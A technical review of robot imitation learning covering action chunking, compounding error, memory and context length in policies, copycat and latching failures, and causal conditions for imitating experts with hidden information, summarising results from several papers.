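One possible reason action chunking helps is that it reduces compounding error. A small mistake takes the robot slightly outside the states in the training data, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, so errors can build up. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in a task of H steps with prediction error ε, a Markov policy's loss of reward can grow in proportion to 2ᴴε. For chunks or delays of k steps, the loss grows no faster than (k + 1)^(H/k) ε. With H = 100 and k = 10, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Both describe worst cases and don't predict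 how real robots will perform.

Chunks and delays have the same bound because both rely on older observations, made when the robot had drifted less. The proof assumes smooth, deterministic physics and a policy that can accurately predict the demonstrator's later actions from the older observation. For robots that move to commanded positions, error grows much more slowly, at about H²ε for a Markov policy and H²ε/k for chunks or delays.

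Varying the amount of data should help to separate compounding error from missing memory, because more demonstrations make the network more accurate but don't give it a record of how long a pause has lasted. On Libero-90, the advantage of chunking over single actions fell from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 31 with 25 and 20 with 50. That decline suggests compounding error matters, but the remaining 20 points could come from either cause.

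Lazzati and colleagues propose a further benefit of chunking, which they call implicit ensembling. A network that predicts twenty actions from each observation learns to predict each action from twenty different observations, so it resembles an ensemble of twenty predictors. Chunking uses these predictors in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one. This might explain why delays performed much worse than chunking on the robomimic tasks, especially Tool Hang.

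| How the robot chooses its actions | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| From the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| In chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| With one fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| With a new random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |
| By averaging recent predictions for the same step | 92.7% | 42.2% |
| In chunks, using five separately trained networks | 94.1% | 87.6% |

Random delays use all the predictors without chunks and recovered most of the gain on Tool Hang. On three real robot-arm tasks, such as taking bread out of a toaster, a fixed delay generally did better than no added delay but worse than chunking. Random delays did at least as well as chunking.

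The comparison with ensembles holds only in part. Ensembles usually help because averaging cancels the errors of individual predictors. Averaging did reduce the prediction error on the robomimic tasks, but its success rate on Tool Hang was only 42.2%. With five networks and chunks of ten, averaging the networks' actions gave a success rate of 74.9% on Tool Hang, while picking a network at random gave 86.7%. On Transport, averaging did better than picking at random, with 41.5% against 22.8%.

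Random switching might help because it frees a stalled robot. In the ten-frame pause, the longer the robot waits, the more likely it is to pull, whereas a robot that averages "wait" and "pull" might only creep slowly. Lazzati and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation, and it would not account for the result on Transport.

### Demonstrations from a script

In another paper from August 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested the role of memory by changing the demonstrator. In their main task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. Their policies received the latest two camera frames and predicted 15 actions. The researchers varied the execution horizon from 1 to 15 and compared three demonstrators, with 200 demonstrations from each.

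The first demonstrator was a program that chose its actions from the current and previous states alone, so two frames contained all the information it used. The second was the same program with human-like habits added. It aimed slightly off target by a hidden amount fixed at the start of each episode, waited up to 16 steps before moving to the next stage, and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. The third was a person.

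With human demonstrations, success rose with the execution horizon, peaked at about six actions and then fell. With the Markov program, success was highest at a horizon of one action and declined almost steadily as the horizon grew. Adding the human-like habits to the program restored the peak at an intermediate horizon.

Zeng and colleagues found the same contrast between human and Markov demonstrators in three other simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, fitting a gear, and completing four kitchen jobs in any order. In the kitchen task, the order of the jobs would have been a hidden variable, so they told the learner which order the program was following, but they had no such label for the human recordings.

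A person and a program differ in more than memory, for example in precision and variety, so the comparison between the two versions of the program is the cleanest evidence. However, Zeng and colleagues ran it only on the table-leg task.

The failures at short horizons also suggest that the robot lacks memory. It hovered over the table leg and repeated its approach without gripping it. In the kitchen, it headed for one object, switched to another nearby and completed neither task. Longer horizons reduce such failures because the robot makes fewer decisions in ambiguous states and does not get stuck in loops shorter than its execution horizon.

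Zeng and colleagues add that trained networks don't reproduce the averaged policy faithfully. A robot that has gone round a loop once is likely to repeat it, so real stalls can last much longer than the 1/11 calculation suggests.

Long horizons also have a drawback, because the robot can't correct itself while it carries out a chunk. In the table-leg task, most failures at long horizons happened because the leg missed its socket or the table top slid away as the robot screwed the leg in.

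Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to test whether compounding error could explain the results. With only 100 demonstrations, a policy trained on the Markov program also did best with a horizon of four. With 200 or more, adding data favoured shorter horizons only slightly.

They also tried a version of DAgger, a standard remedy for compounding error. In each of three rounds, they let the policy run until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked where each failure began. The scripted expert then took over from that point, and they added 40 of its corrections to the training data. This shortened the best horizon slightly for the Markov program and had no noticeable effect for the program with human-like habits. The corrections improved basic skills such as insertion, but they contained the same ambiguous pauses and repetitions because they came from the same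 history-dependent demonstrator.

### The dispute over why chunking works

The strongest evidence that chunking can help without any hidden memory comes from *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025). Policies trained on Tool Hang with complete state information and 100 expert demonstrations succeeded far more often when they carried out slightly longer chunks. The number of actions the policy carried out mattered much more than the number it predicted.

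Their explanation relies on stability. Suppose two copies of a robot start in slightly different positions and receive the same commands. The system is stable if the distance between them shrinks over time:

‖xₜ − xₜ′‖ ≤ C ρᵗ⁻¹ ‖x₁ − x₁′‖, with C ≥ 1 and 0 < ρ < 1.

Their full definition also requires that the effects of small differences in the commands fade in the same way. A robot that follows position commands through a fast low-level controller usually behaves like this.

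A learned policy can destroy this stability by reacting to small deviations with commands that enlarge them. During a chunk the policy does not react, so the deviation fades. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error over a whole run stays within a constant factor of the prediction error, regardless of task length. The chunk length needed grows only logarithmically with constants that describe the system. Predicting a chunk but carrying out only its first action does not give this guarantee. Chunking may not help if the robot is unstable without feedback.

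The theory applies to a deterministic Markov expert and a learner that receives the full state, so hidden memory cannot explain why chunking works there. Zeng and colleagues, who also describe the Tool Hang expert as deterministic and Markov, offer two possible reasons why the results with that expert differ from their own. The first is that 100 demonstrations are too few, which leaves a lot of compounding error. Their own policies also did better with chunks when trained on only 100 demonstrations from a Markov program.

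Zeng and colleagues' second reason is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. They argue that if the training data include only its successes, the demonstrations may no longer be Markovian. This can happen with an expert that acts partly at random, because selection favours lucky choices. But a deterministic Markov expert always takes the same action in a given state, and discarding its failed runs does not change that action. If the expert was deterministic and Markov, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, this reason fails and the first is the better one.

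Zeng and colleagues also tested disturbing the expert's movements during some demonstrations while recording its intended commands, a remedy that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Some settings improved success but did not clearly shift the best horizon. They caution that the test has biases in both directions. The disturbances can make the demonstrator's intentions harder to infer, which favours long horizons, but the mismatch between intended commands and actual movements also makes later actions in a chunk less reliable, which favours short ones.

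The evidence fits several causes acting together, and their importance depends on the data. Compounding error matters most when demonstrations are scarce. If the demonstrator is human and the policy receives only one or two frames, missing memory matters regardless of the number of demonstrations. Both causes probably affected Lazzati and colleagues' Libero experiments, which used at most 50 demonstrations per task. The case for ensembling is less settled, because averaging and random choice had opposite effects on Tool Hang and Transport.

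*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) deals directly with demonstrators whose actions depend on the past. It proves that a policy which predicts chunks can closely match such a demonstrator's distribution of states and actions at each time step. The policy predicts sequences of simple controllers instead of raw commands. Each controller steers the robot back towards the planned path, so the robot still responds to small disturbances during a chunk.

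The proof requires the full state, an accurate model of the demonstrator's choices and a rule that can change from one chunk to the next, which amounts to giving the policy a clock. For the most general version, Block and colleagues also add noise to the states during training and execution. As with the walker who has a clock, a match at each time step does not guarantee a match over whole paths. A demonstrator might choose one side of an obstacle and stay on it, while the policy could switch sides between chunks and still be on each side as often as the demonstrator at each time step. Matching whole sequences of actions requires stronger assumptions.

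### Longer context in place of longer chunks

If chunks mainly make up for missing memory, a policy that receives more past observations should not need them. Zeng and colleagues tested this by varying the number of past observations, called the context length. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best execution horizon was six actions for a context of 2 frames, but only one or two actions for a context of 16 or 20.

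These policies used older frames because they had two image encoders, one for the latest two frames and one for the whole context. During training, the first encoder's output was blanked out in 30% of examples so that the policy could not rely on recent frames alone. A simpler network without the second encoder showed the same trend, though its success varied more between horizons.

With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human-like habits, the best long-context policy succeeded in 93.2% of episodes with an execution horizon below four, and the best two-frame policy succeeded in 90.6% with a horizon of six. This difference in success rate is fairly weak evidence, because it is only about 1.5 standard errors with the 500 episodes Zeng and colleagues ran per policy, and each figure is the best of many configurations. The change in the best horizon is more convincing, because they found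 it in all four simulated tasks.

They found it on real robots too. One task was to tip exactly one pill from a bottle into its cap, and the other was to slide a paper slip into a plastic bag barely larger than the slip. The robots acted ten times per second, and each figure below comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Context length | Horizon of 2 | Horizon of 4 | Horizon of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
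| Pill | 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 frames | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 frames | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 frames | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 frames | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Twenty trials are too few to rank individual policies. For the pill task, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97% for the best eight-frame policy and from 53% to 89% for the best two-frame policy. Pooling the two tasks gives a clearer comparison. With a horizon of two, extending the context from two frames to eight raised successes from 22 to 35 out of 40. With a horizon of eight, it lowered them from 31 to 23. Quick reactions help in both tasks because the robot has to stop tipping as soon as one pill falls and adjust when the paper bends. But with only two frames, a policy that reacts quickly has too little information about what it was doing.

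More context can make a policy worse. In both real tasks, policies with twelve frames did worse than those with eight at the shorter horizons. Each extra frame multiplies the possible inputs, so the policy is more likely to meet a combination it never saw in training. Long-context policies often did best when Zeng and colleagues stopped training early. In the pill task, using the final network instead of an earlier version lowered success by up to 40%.

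In one simulator's version of the block-pushing task, success fell substantially as the context grew. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy relied on misleading patterns in its history, and that the simulator's sparse images made this worse. Lazzati and colleagues report more generally that policies given a full history typically perform very poorly when data are limited, and that policies given a single delayed observation perform much better.

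## Policies that remember, and why they copy past actions

Giving a policy past observations as well as the current one is the obvious way to imitate a demonstrator whose actions depend on the past, but it has often made robots worse at the task. With unlimited data, the extra observations cannot make the best achievable predictions worse, because a policy can ignore inputs it does not need. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier studies in which policies did best with a single frame. With more frames, such policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations better but earned less reward, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the result.

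### A car that never starts

Wen and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. Suppose a recording contains 60 frames of braking followed by 40 of accelerating. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, and it does about as well on held-out recordings of other traffic lights. But when this policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, so it keeps braking after the light turns green and the car never starts.

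Sampling actions at random doesn't solve the problem. In the recording, braking is followed by more braking 59 times and by acceleration once. A policy that has learned only this pattern will accelerate with probability 1/60 at each frame, whatever the colour of the light.

The policy can copy the previous action even if it isn't given as an input, because two consecutive frames show how the car has just moved. Wen and colleagues expect copying when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations make past actions easy to recover. A policy that responds to the light would predict the recording perfectly, but copying gets only one frame in a hundred wrong. The car's motion is probably also easier for a network to detect than the colour of a small lamp.

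*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the general problem, in which a cloned policy can attribute the expert's actions to something that merely accompanies their cause. In a recording of a driver waiting at a red light, for example, the previous action predicts the next one because the light causes both. This correlation stops being reliable once the policy produces the previous action itself. A related failure, latching, arises when the expert reacts to something the learner can't see.

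De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible sets of causes, then used further interaction with the environment to find the right set. In their experiments, they added the previous action to the input by hand. Wen and colleagues tested whether the same confusion arises when a network has to recover that action from past observations.

### Hiding the previous action

The experiments used six standard simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker move forward. The experts were reinforcement learning programs with full information. The cloned policies received joint positions from the latest two steps but no velocities, so they needed past positions to infer how fast anything was moving.

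To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained one small network to predict each of the expert's actions from the previous nine, and another to do the same for the cloned policy's actions. The cloned policy's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. The mean squared error was lower by a factor of about 3 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and almost 40 for a simulated humanoid. The policies whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Some of the policies cloned for HalfCheetah never moved the robot from rest.

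This test does not prove copying, because a policy that merely smoothed out random variation in the expert's actions would also be easier to predict. Removing the information that copying requires gives better evidence.

Wen and colleagues divided the policy into an encoder, which turns the history into a set of features eₜ, and a decoder, which chooses the action from those features. A third network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the features, while training pushes the encoder to make this difficult. Hiding everything about the previous action would be harmful, because the correct next action is usually similar. They therefore also gave the adversary the expert's next action. The encoder then tries to increase

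H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ),

the adversary's uncertainty about the previous action when it already knows the next one. The encoder gains nothing by hiding information that the two actions share. At the traffic light, it has to hide whether an accelerating car was already moving, so the first green frame should look to the decoder like any other frame that calls for acceleration.

The full method combined this target-conditioned adversary with an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the features and penalises the encoder for passing on more information than necessary. The table shows the average reward per episode.

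| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

Even when policies copied past actions, a second frame helped in every task except Humanoid. On Hopper, training with the adversary but without the bottleneck raised reward from 293 to 683, although the policy's error in predicting held-out expert actions was about ten times as high. Choosing between the two policies by held-out error would therefore have selected the policy with the lower reward.

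The method brought no significant improvement with camera images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simpler approach for images. One network learns to predict only the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, from the history. A second network chooses the action from the current frame and the first network's features. Copying the previous action means predicting no change, so the first network has to learn which events make the expert brake or accelerate. This approach did better than earlier remedies in a driving simulator and three of the control tasks.

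### Policies that use the past too little

By 2025, many robot policies were diffusion models, which generate a chunk of actions by refining random noise. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, ran a similar predictability test on three robomimic tasks. As in Wen and colleagues' experiments, policies trained by ordinary regression produced actions that were more predictable than the expert's. Diffusion policies scored 10 to 100 times lower than the expert on the predictability measure. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions, though random jitter in the policies' output could also lower the score.

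Their remedy, past-token prediction, does almost the opposite of the adversary. It trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, which encourages the policy to retain information about them. While controlling the robot, the policy can also generate several candidate action sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did.

Past-token prediction helps only if past actions reveal the stage of the task. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, in *Long-Context Robot Imitation Learning by Focusing on Key History Frames*, tested it on a robot searching six drawers for a key. The robot pulls away from a drawer both when it finds no key and when it fails to grip the handle, so it cannot tell from its past movements whether it has searched that drawer. Past-token prediction never succeeded on this task, but it raised the success rate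 from 5% to 40% on a task that involved swapping mugs in a coffee machine.

### Choosing what to remember

Sobol Mark and colleagues' own method, Big Picture Policies, gives the policy the current frame and the first frame of each key event detected so far. The designer chooses the events, such as a successful scoop, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks the robot's wrist camera for them about once a second. A robot that misses the sugar three times before getting a spoonful therefore has nearly the same memory as one that succeeds at once.

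In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the policy a longer history but let it use that history only when a learned gate opens. To train the gate, they compare a policy with memory to one without. They label a step as needing memory if the error of the policy without memory on held-out demonstrations is more than ten times that of the policy with memory. The gate stayed shut almost all the time on robomimic tasks, and 73% of the time even on a task that required remembering a colour. Copying past actions can also reduce held-out error, so the high threshold is probably important. When they trained the gate and the policy together, the gate tended to stay open and the policy overfitted.

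*VPWEM* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two latest frames as working memory and uses a network to compress older frames into two summary vectors, the episodic memory. The network learns what to keep as it is trained to predict the demonstrator's actions. *Chronos* passes every frame through a model that updates a running summary of the whole episode.

Ordinary computer code can also store memory. In *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) leave the robot policy π0.5 without a memory and add a program that records the current stage, counts repeated actions and notes which object belongs where. The program steers the policy's actions towards the next goal. A coding agent revises the program after practice runs, and the researchers freeze the program's rules before testing.

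| Method | Stored | Discarded | Tasks that need memory | Tasks that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-token prediction, Torne and colleagues | The latest 16 observations | Anything older | Largest gains, on two long simulated tasks | Smaller gains on most tasks |
| Key moments, Sobol Mark and colleagues | The current frame and one frame per event | All other past frames | 53.6% success, against 12.8% with raw history and 14.4% with none | Not tested |
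| Gated memory, Gao and colleagues | Typically 120 past actions and 15 images | Older steps, and the whole history while the gate is shut | 30.1% average improvement over long-history policies | Similar to policies without history |
| Working and episodic memory, Lei and colleagues | Two recent frames and two summary vectors | Most detail from older frames | 67% success on a real robot, against 37% with a short history | Similar to existing policies |
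| Full-history summary, *Chronos* | A running summary of every step | Whatever the summary fails to retain | 73.6% success, against 50.8% for another memory model and 11.2% for π0.5 | 70.0%, against 59.5% for the best alternative |
| Memory in code, Zhao and colleagues | Stage, counts and object assignments | Most visual detail | 60.1% success, against 41.3% for π0.5 alone | Not tested |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and comparison policies differ. *Chronos* takes most of its competitors' results from published reports. It also generates actions in a new way, which may explain its advantage on tasks that don't need memory. Some real-robot samples are small. For example, the drawer search success rates of 33.3% with key moments and 11.1% without history could come from as few as nine trials each.

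An advantage of Zhao and colleagues' comparison is that π0.5 has the same weights with and without the program. But the program also locates objects and guides the arm towards them, which could help even if the robot had nothing to remember. The researchers also excluded tasks that π0.5 could solve from visible cues and tasks it failed mainly because of the physical movements. These exclusions make the benchmark a better test of memory, but the program would probably improve performance less on an ordinary mixture of tasks.

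### Why studies disagree about raw histories

In two of these studies, long raw histories often hurt performance, even in policies that predict chunks of actions. On robomimic tasks, Gao and colleagues found that diffusion policies with 120 past steps did much worse than those with 16 or none. Lei and colleagues varied the context length of a past-token policy on a simulated task of unloading a dishwasher. The success rate rose only from 46.1% with 4 frames to 49.6% with 64, then fell to 40.4% with 128. Their memory method reached 58.3%.

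Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute such failures to poor coverage of possible histories. If a robot can meet ten distinguishable situations at each step, there are up to 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and a few hundred demonstrations cover almost none of them. Demonstrators also make few mistakes, so their data contain few of the missed grasps and repeated attempts that soon appear in a learned policy's history. On a marshmallow-scooping task, a policy given raw history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper.

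They tested this explanation on a simulated robot entering a seven-digit password. The relevant hidden variable is the number of buttons already pressed, so they trained the image encoder to predict that number. Its predictions improved on unseen expert runs, but their accuracy on the robot's own runs fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The encoder had learned to predict the count from features that were reliable only when an expert was in control. The copycat problem involves the same mismatch, but the mismatch can occur without the policy copying an action.

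If coverage is the problem, more varied histories should help. *Short-to-Long Distillation* tests this by using a short-context policy to generate training data for a long-context one, with noise added to vary the action histories. The long-context policy matched its teacher in static simulations and did up to 40% better in simulations with random changes.

More demonstrations can have the same effect. On the mug task, adding demonstrations at first lowered the success rate of Sobol Mark and colleagues' raw-history policy, but with enough demonstrations it matched the policy that used key moments.

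*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for raw histories. The researchers trained nearly 200 policies with different context lengths, network designs and amounts of data. On a simple lifting task, longer contexts did not hurt performance, even with half the usual number of demonstrations. On harder tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block, long contexts lowered success when data were scarce, but the drop shrank with more demonstrations. This fits Zeng and colleagues' mixed results with longer contexts and Lazzati and colleagues' remark that full histories do poorly when data are limited.

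In two new tasks, a robot has to move an object to the centre of a table, retreat, and then return the object to its original position. It grasps the object in one task and pushes it in the other, and pushing is harder to control. With half the usual data, long-context policies did reasonably well at grasping but badly at pushing. When they managed to push the object back to one of the possible starting positions, it was usually the correct one. The policies had therefore learned what to remember, but the longer input had made the physical skill harder to learn.

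Network design also accounts for some of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues found that the transformer design Torne and colleagues used often failed as the context grew. A convolutional network did much better with cross-attention, which lets it give different weights to different past frames. Some of the failures that Torne and colleagues blamed on raw history may therefore come from the network they chose.

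Chunk length also matters. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that policies with raw history did much better when they learned to predict 50 actions instead of 10, even if the robot carried out only 10 before looking again. This is probably because the previous action helps to predict the next one but is little help in predicting one 50 steps later. Zhang and colleagues got a different result on Tool Hang, but their learner had no hidden memory to recover.

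Studies disagree on whether freezing the image encoder helps. Torne and colleagues train the encoder on short contexts and then freeze it to save computer memory. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced this method and found that freezing contributed to its success, but Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it made policies using raw histories perform substantially worse. A frozen encoder has fewer ways to overfit, but it can't learn to represent details that matter only later, so the best choice may depend on the task.

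Raw history can therefore work well with enough demonstrations and a suitable network. Agarwal and colleagues achieved high success on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations and a context of 92 frames. When data are scarce, storing less is a reasonable way to reduce the number of histories a policy has to learn. Agarwal and colleagues propose another approach, which is to train one policy on a mixture of short and long contexts. With half the usual data, this raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of their best policy with a fixed long context.

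### Tasks that need memory and demonstrators who use it

A task needs memory if no policy can do it reliably from the current observation alone. Returning a cup to its original place needs memory, for example, because the cup's current position does not show where it came from. A demonstrator may also use memory on a task that does not need it, like the operator who alternates between drawer handles.

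Robomimic tasks are Markovian, as researchers often say, but the people who recorded the demonstrations may not have acted on the current state alone. Mandlekar and colleagues' recurrent policy did far better than a memoryless one on Transport, for example. Gao and colleagues found that their policies didn't need a long history on robomimic tasks, but those policies predicted chunks of actions, which can make up for some missing memory.

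If only the demonstrator relies on memory, action chunks or demonstrations without pauses may be a sufficient remedy. The robot may also not need to reproduce the demonstrator's habit, since a robot that always uses the left handle opens the drawer just as well. If the task itself needs memory, the robot has to retain the relevant fact until it acts on it.

One of Gao and colleagues' simulated tasks involves both kinds of memory. The robot lifts a cube from a coloured bin, the bins change colour, and the robot has to put the cube in the bin that now has the original colour. The scripted demonstrator holds the cube in the air for two seconds before placing it. A policy without history never put the cube down, because its input did not show how long it had been waiting. A policy with 16 past steps ended the pause but chose a bin at random. A policy with 120 steps remembered the colour and succeeded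 every time.

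## Imitating a demonstrator who sees more than the learner

A longer memory can only recover information that was recorded. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which the expert is a driver who can hear car horns, but the learner has only cameras. Let F, B and S describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds if an odd number of them equal 1, and the driver reacts exactly when it sounds. The reward is 1 for reacting to a horn or staying on course without one, and 0 otherwise, so the driver always scores 1.

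A learner with front, rear and side cameras can also score 1, because it can work out from the three views whether the horn sounded. Without the side camera, every policy has an expected score of 0.5, because S is effectively a coin toss and the other two views contain no information about it. More demonstrations do not help, and neither does a record of earlier moments if the side traffic keeps changing at random.

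### When imitation is possible

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on unobserved confounders (variables that influence both the action and the reward), worked out exactly when a learner can match an expert at a single decision. Their test uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects. The test deletes the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the reward then runs through other variables, such as shared causes. The learner can imitate the expert if it can observe, before acting, a set of variables that makes the action and the reward statistically independent in this reduced diagram. It should then copy the expert's action probabilities given those variables.

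This works because, once those variables are known, anything else that influenced the expert's choice affects the reward only through the action. The learner can therefore draw a new action with the same probabilities and get the same distribution of rewards. The operator who alternates between drawer handles passes the test, since the habit doesn't affect whether the drawer opens. The driver without a side camera fails it, because the side traffic influences both the driver's action and which action is right. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that standard cloning is sufficient when a condition like this holds.

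Kumor and colleagues extend the test to sequences of actions. They work backwards from the last action, assuming at each step that the learner already controls all later actions. An action passes if it meets the single-decision condition, or if it can no longer affect the reward because later actions make up for it. The learner can therefore match the expert overall even if it has to guess at first. Their efficient algorithm finds suitable inputs for every action whenever such inputs exist.

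They also prove a worst-case result: when the test fails, there is some world consistent with the diagram in which no learner can match the expert. In simulations with 10,000 random worlds for each of four diagrams, cloning from the wrong inputs changed the average reward by only 0.13 to 0.27 percentage points. With the right inputs, the difference was about 0.05 points, which was mostly sampling error. The drop from 1 to 0.5 in the horn example is large because the reward depends entirely on the missing variable.

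A hidden variable may also matter only some of the time. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, consider a driver who adjusts to a speed limit that the data omit. In heavy traffic, the driver's speed no longer depends on the limit, so a learner can copy it. Accounting for such exceptions makes imitation possible in more cases, but Jamshidi et al. prove that deciding whether it is possible is then NP-hard. So there is probably no efficient method that works for every diagram.

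Giving the learner more inputs can worsen its performance. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk through a maze in the wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. The compass has no effect on the robot's movement or the reward, and their causal analysis excludes it from the learner's inputs. When the wind pattern changed after training, a robot trained by ordinary cloning, which used the compass, never reached the goal in a medium-sized maze. A robot trained by cloning without the compass reached it in 77.9% of runs, compared with 87.6% for the expert.

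In a larger maze, cloning without the compass reached 39.8%, a version that also practised in the maze reached 58.9%, and the expert reached 55.9%. These results are mainly evidence about a misleading sensor, because removing the compass does not give the learner its heading. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the strict condition for imitation fails here. They also tested three other learning methods with and without the compass. Both versions did about equally well while the wind pattern stayed the same, so a test under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem.

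### A learner that trusts its own guesses

Some private information lasts long enough for a learner to discover it. If a drawer runner is stiff throughout an episode, the robot can infer this from how the drawer moves. But a policy that learns from histories of states and actions can make wrong inferences from its own behaviour.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A learner that does not know picks a box at random. If it then uses a model of the expert's recordings to predict what is inside, it is certain of a prize, because the expert only opened boxes that contained one, but the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion and argue that it also affects language models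 that continue their own text.

Over many steps, the same error can cause latching, in which a policy repeats its own earlier action because it treats that action as if an expert had chosen it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study this in a version of Ortega and colleagues' causal bandit. In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses among several levers, called arms. Here one arm, c, is correct throughout an episode, and the expert knows which arm it is and usually pulls it. Each pull produces positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong.

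Let aᵢ be the arm pulled at step i and oᵢ the feedback. A model fitted to the expert's recordings updates its belief about c as follows:

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) ∏ᵢ π_E(aᵢ | c) p(oᵢ | aᵢ, c).

This is correct when the expert is pulling the arms, because the expert's choices reveal what the expert knows. When the learner is pulling them, the correct formula is

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) ∏ᵢ p(oᵢ | aᵢ, c).

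The factor π_E(aᵢ | c) drops out because the learner chose aᵢ without knowing c. The learner's choice may depend on earlier feedback, but the formula already includes that feedback. In causal inference, an action set from outside like this is an intervention, written do(aᵢ). The learner can learn about c from the action's result, but not from having chosen the action.

Suppose there are five arms, the expert pulls the correct one with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.025, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. If the learner pulls a wrong arm and gets negative feedback, the faulty formula multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any particular other, is the correct one by 0.9/0.025 = 36 for the action and by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the feedback. The product is about 15, so the learner becomes more confident in the arm despite the negative feedback. The correct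 formula multiplies the odds only by 0.43.

| After one wrong pull and negative feedback | Faulty formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the pulled arm against any other arm | 15 to 1 | 0.43 to 1 |
| Probability that the pulled arm is correct | 79% | 10% |
| Probability that the learner pulls it again | 72% | 11% |

The last row assumes the learner acts by averaging the expert's policy over its current belief about c. If the learner pulls the same wrong arm again and gets negative feedback again, the faulty formula raises its confidence to 98%.

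More data or a larger network would not correct the faulty formula, because it already predicts the expert's recordings as well as possible, unlike a policy that copies past actions at a traffic light.

### When latching becomes permanent

Very reliable feedback can overcome the error. To see how reliable it must be, suppose the learner is almost certain that a wrong arm, w, is correct. Let e be the expert's error rate, f the feedback's error rate and K the number of arms. The learner pulls w with probability p = 1 − e and the correct arm, c, with probability q = e/(K − 1).

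Consider the logarithm of the odds for w against c under the faulty formula. Pulling w raises it by log(p/q), and pulling c lowers it by the same amount. After either pull, the feedback lowers it on average by

D(f) = (1 − 2f) log((1 − f)/f).

Pulling any other arm makes no difference to this comparison. The average change per step is therefore

(p − q) log(p/q) − (p + q) D(f).

If this is positive, the learner's belief in the wrong arm tends to grow, and it may never recover. Dividing by p + q and writing r for q/(p + q) turns the expression into D(r) − D(f). D falls steadily between 0 and one half, so the boundary is at f = r, where

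r = e / ((K − 1)(1 − e) + e).

The number r is the share of wrong pulls among the expert's pulls of either the correct arm or one particular wrong arm. The learner can escape if the feedback is wrong less often than r. With five arms and an expert error of 10%, r is only 2.7%, so feedback that is wrong 30% of the time is far too unreliable. Feedback that is wrong more than 97.3% of the time would also let the learner escape, because a learner that knows the error rate can reverse the feedback.

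A less accurate expert is safer to imitate in this respect. If the expert is wrong half the time, r rises to 20%, because the learner treats each pull as weaker evidence. Between the two limits, latching is possible but not certain, since the learner may pull the right arm early.

Ortega and colleagues' simulation falls in the range where latching is possible. Their expert pulled the best of five arms 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time, which gives an r of 14%. The feedback was wrong 25% of the time. They show three runs of twenty pulls for each formula. The learner settled mainly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs with the faulty formula, but was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs with the correct one.

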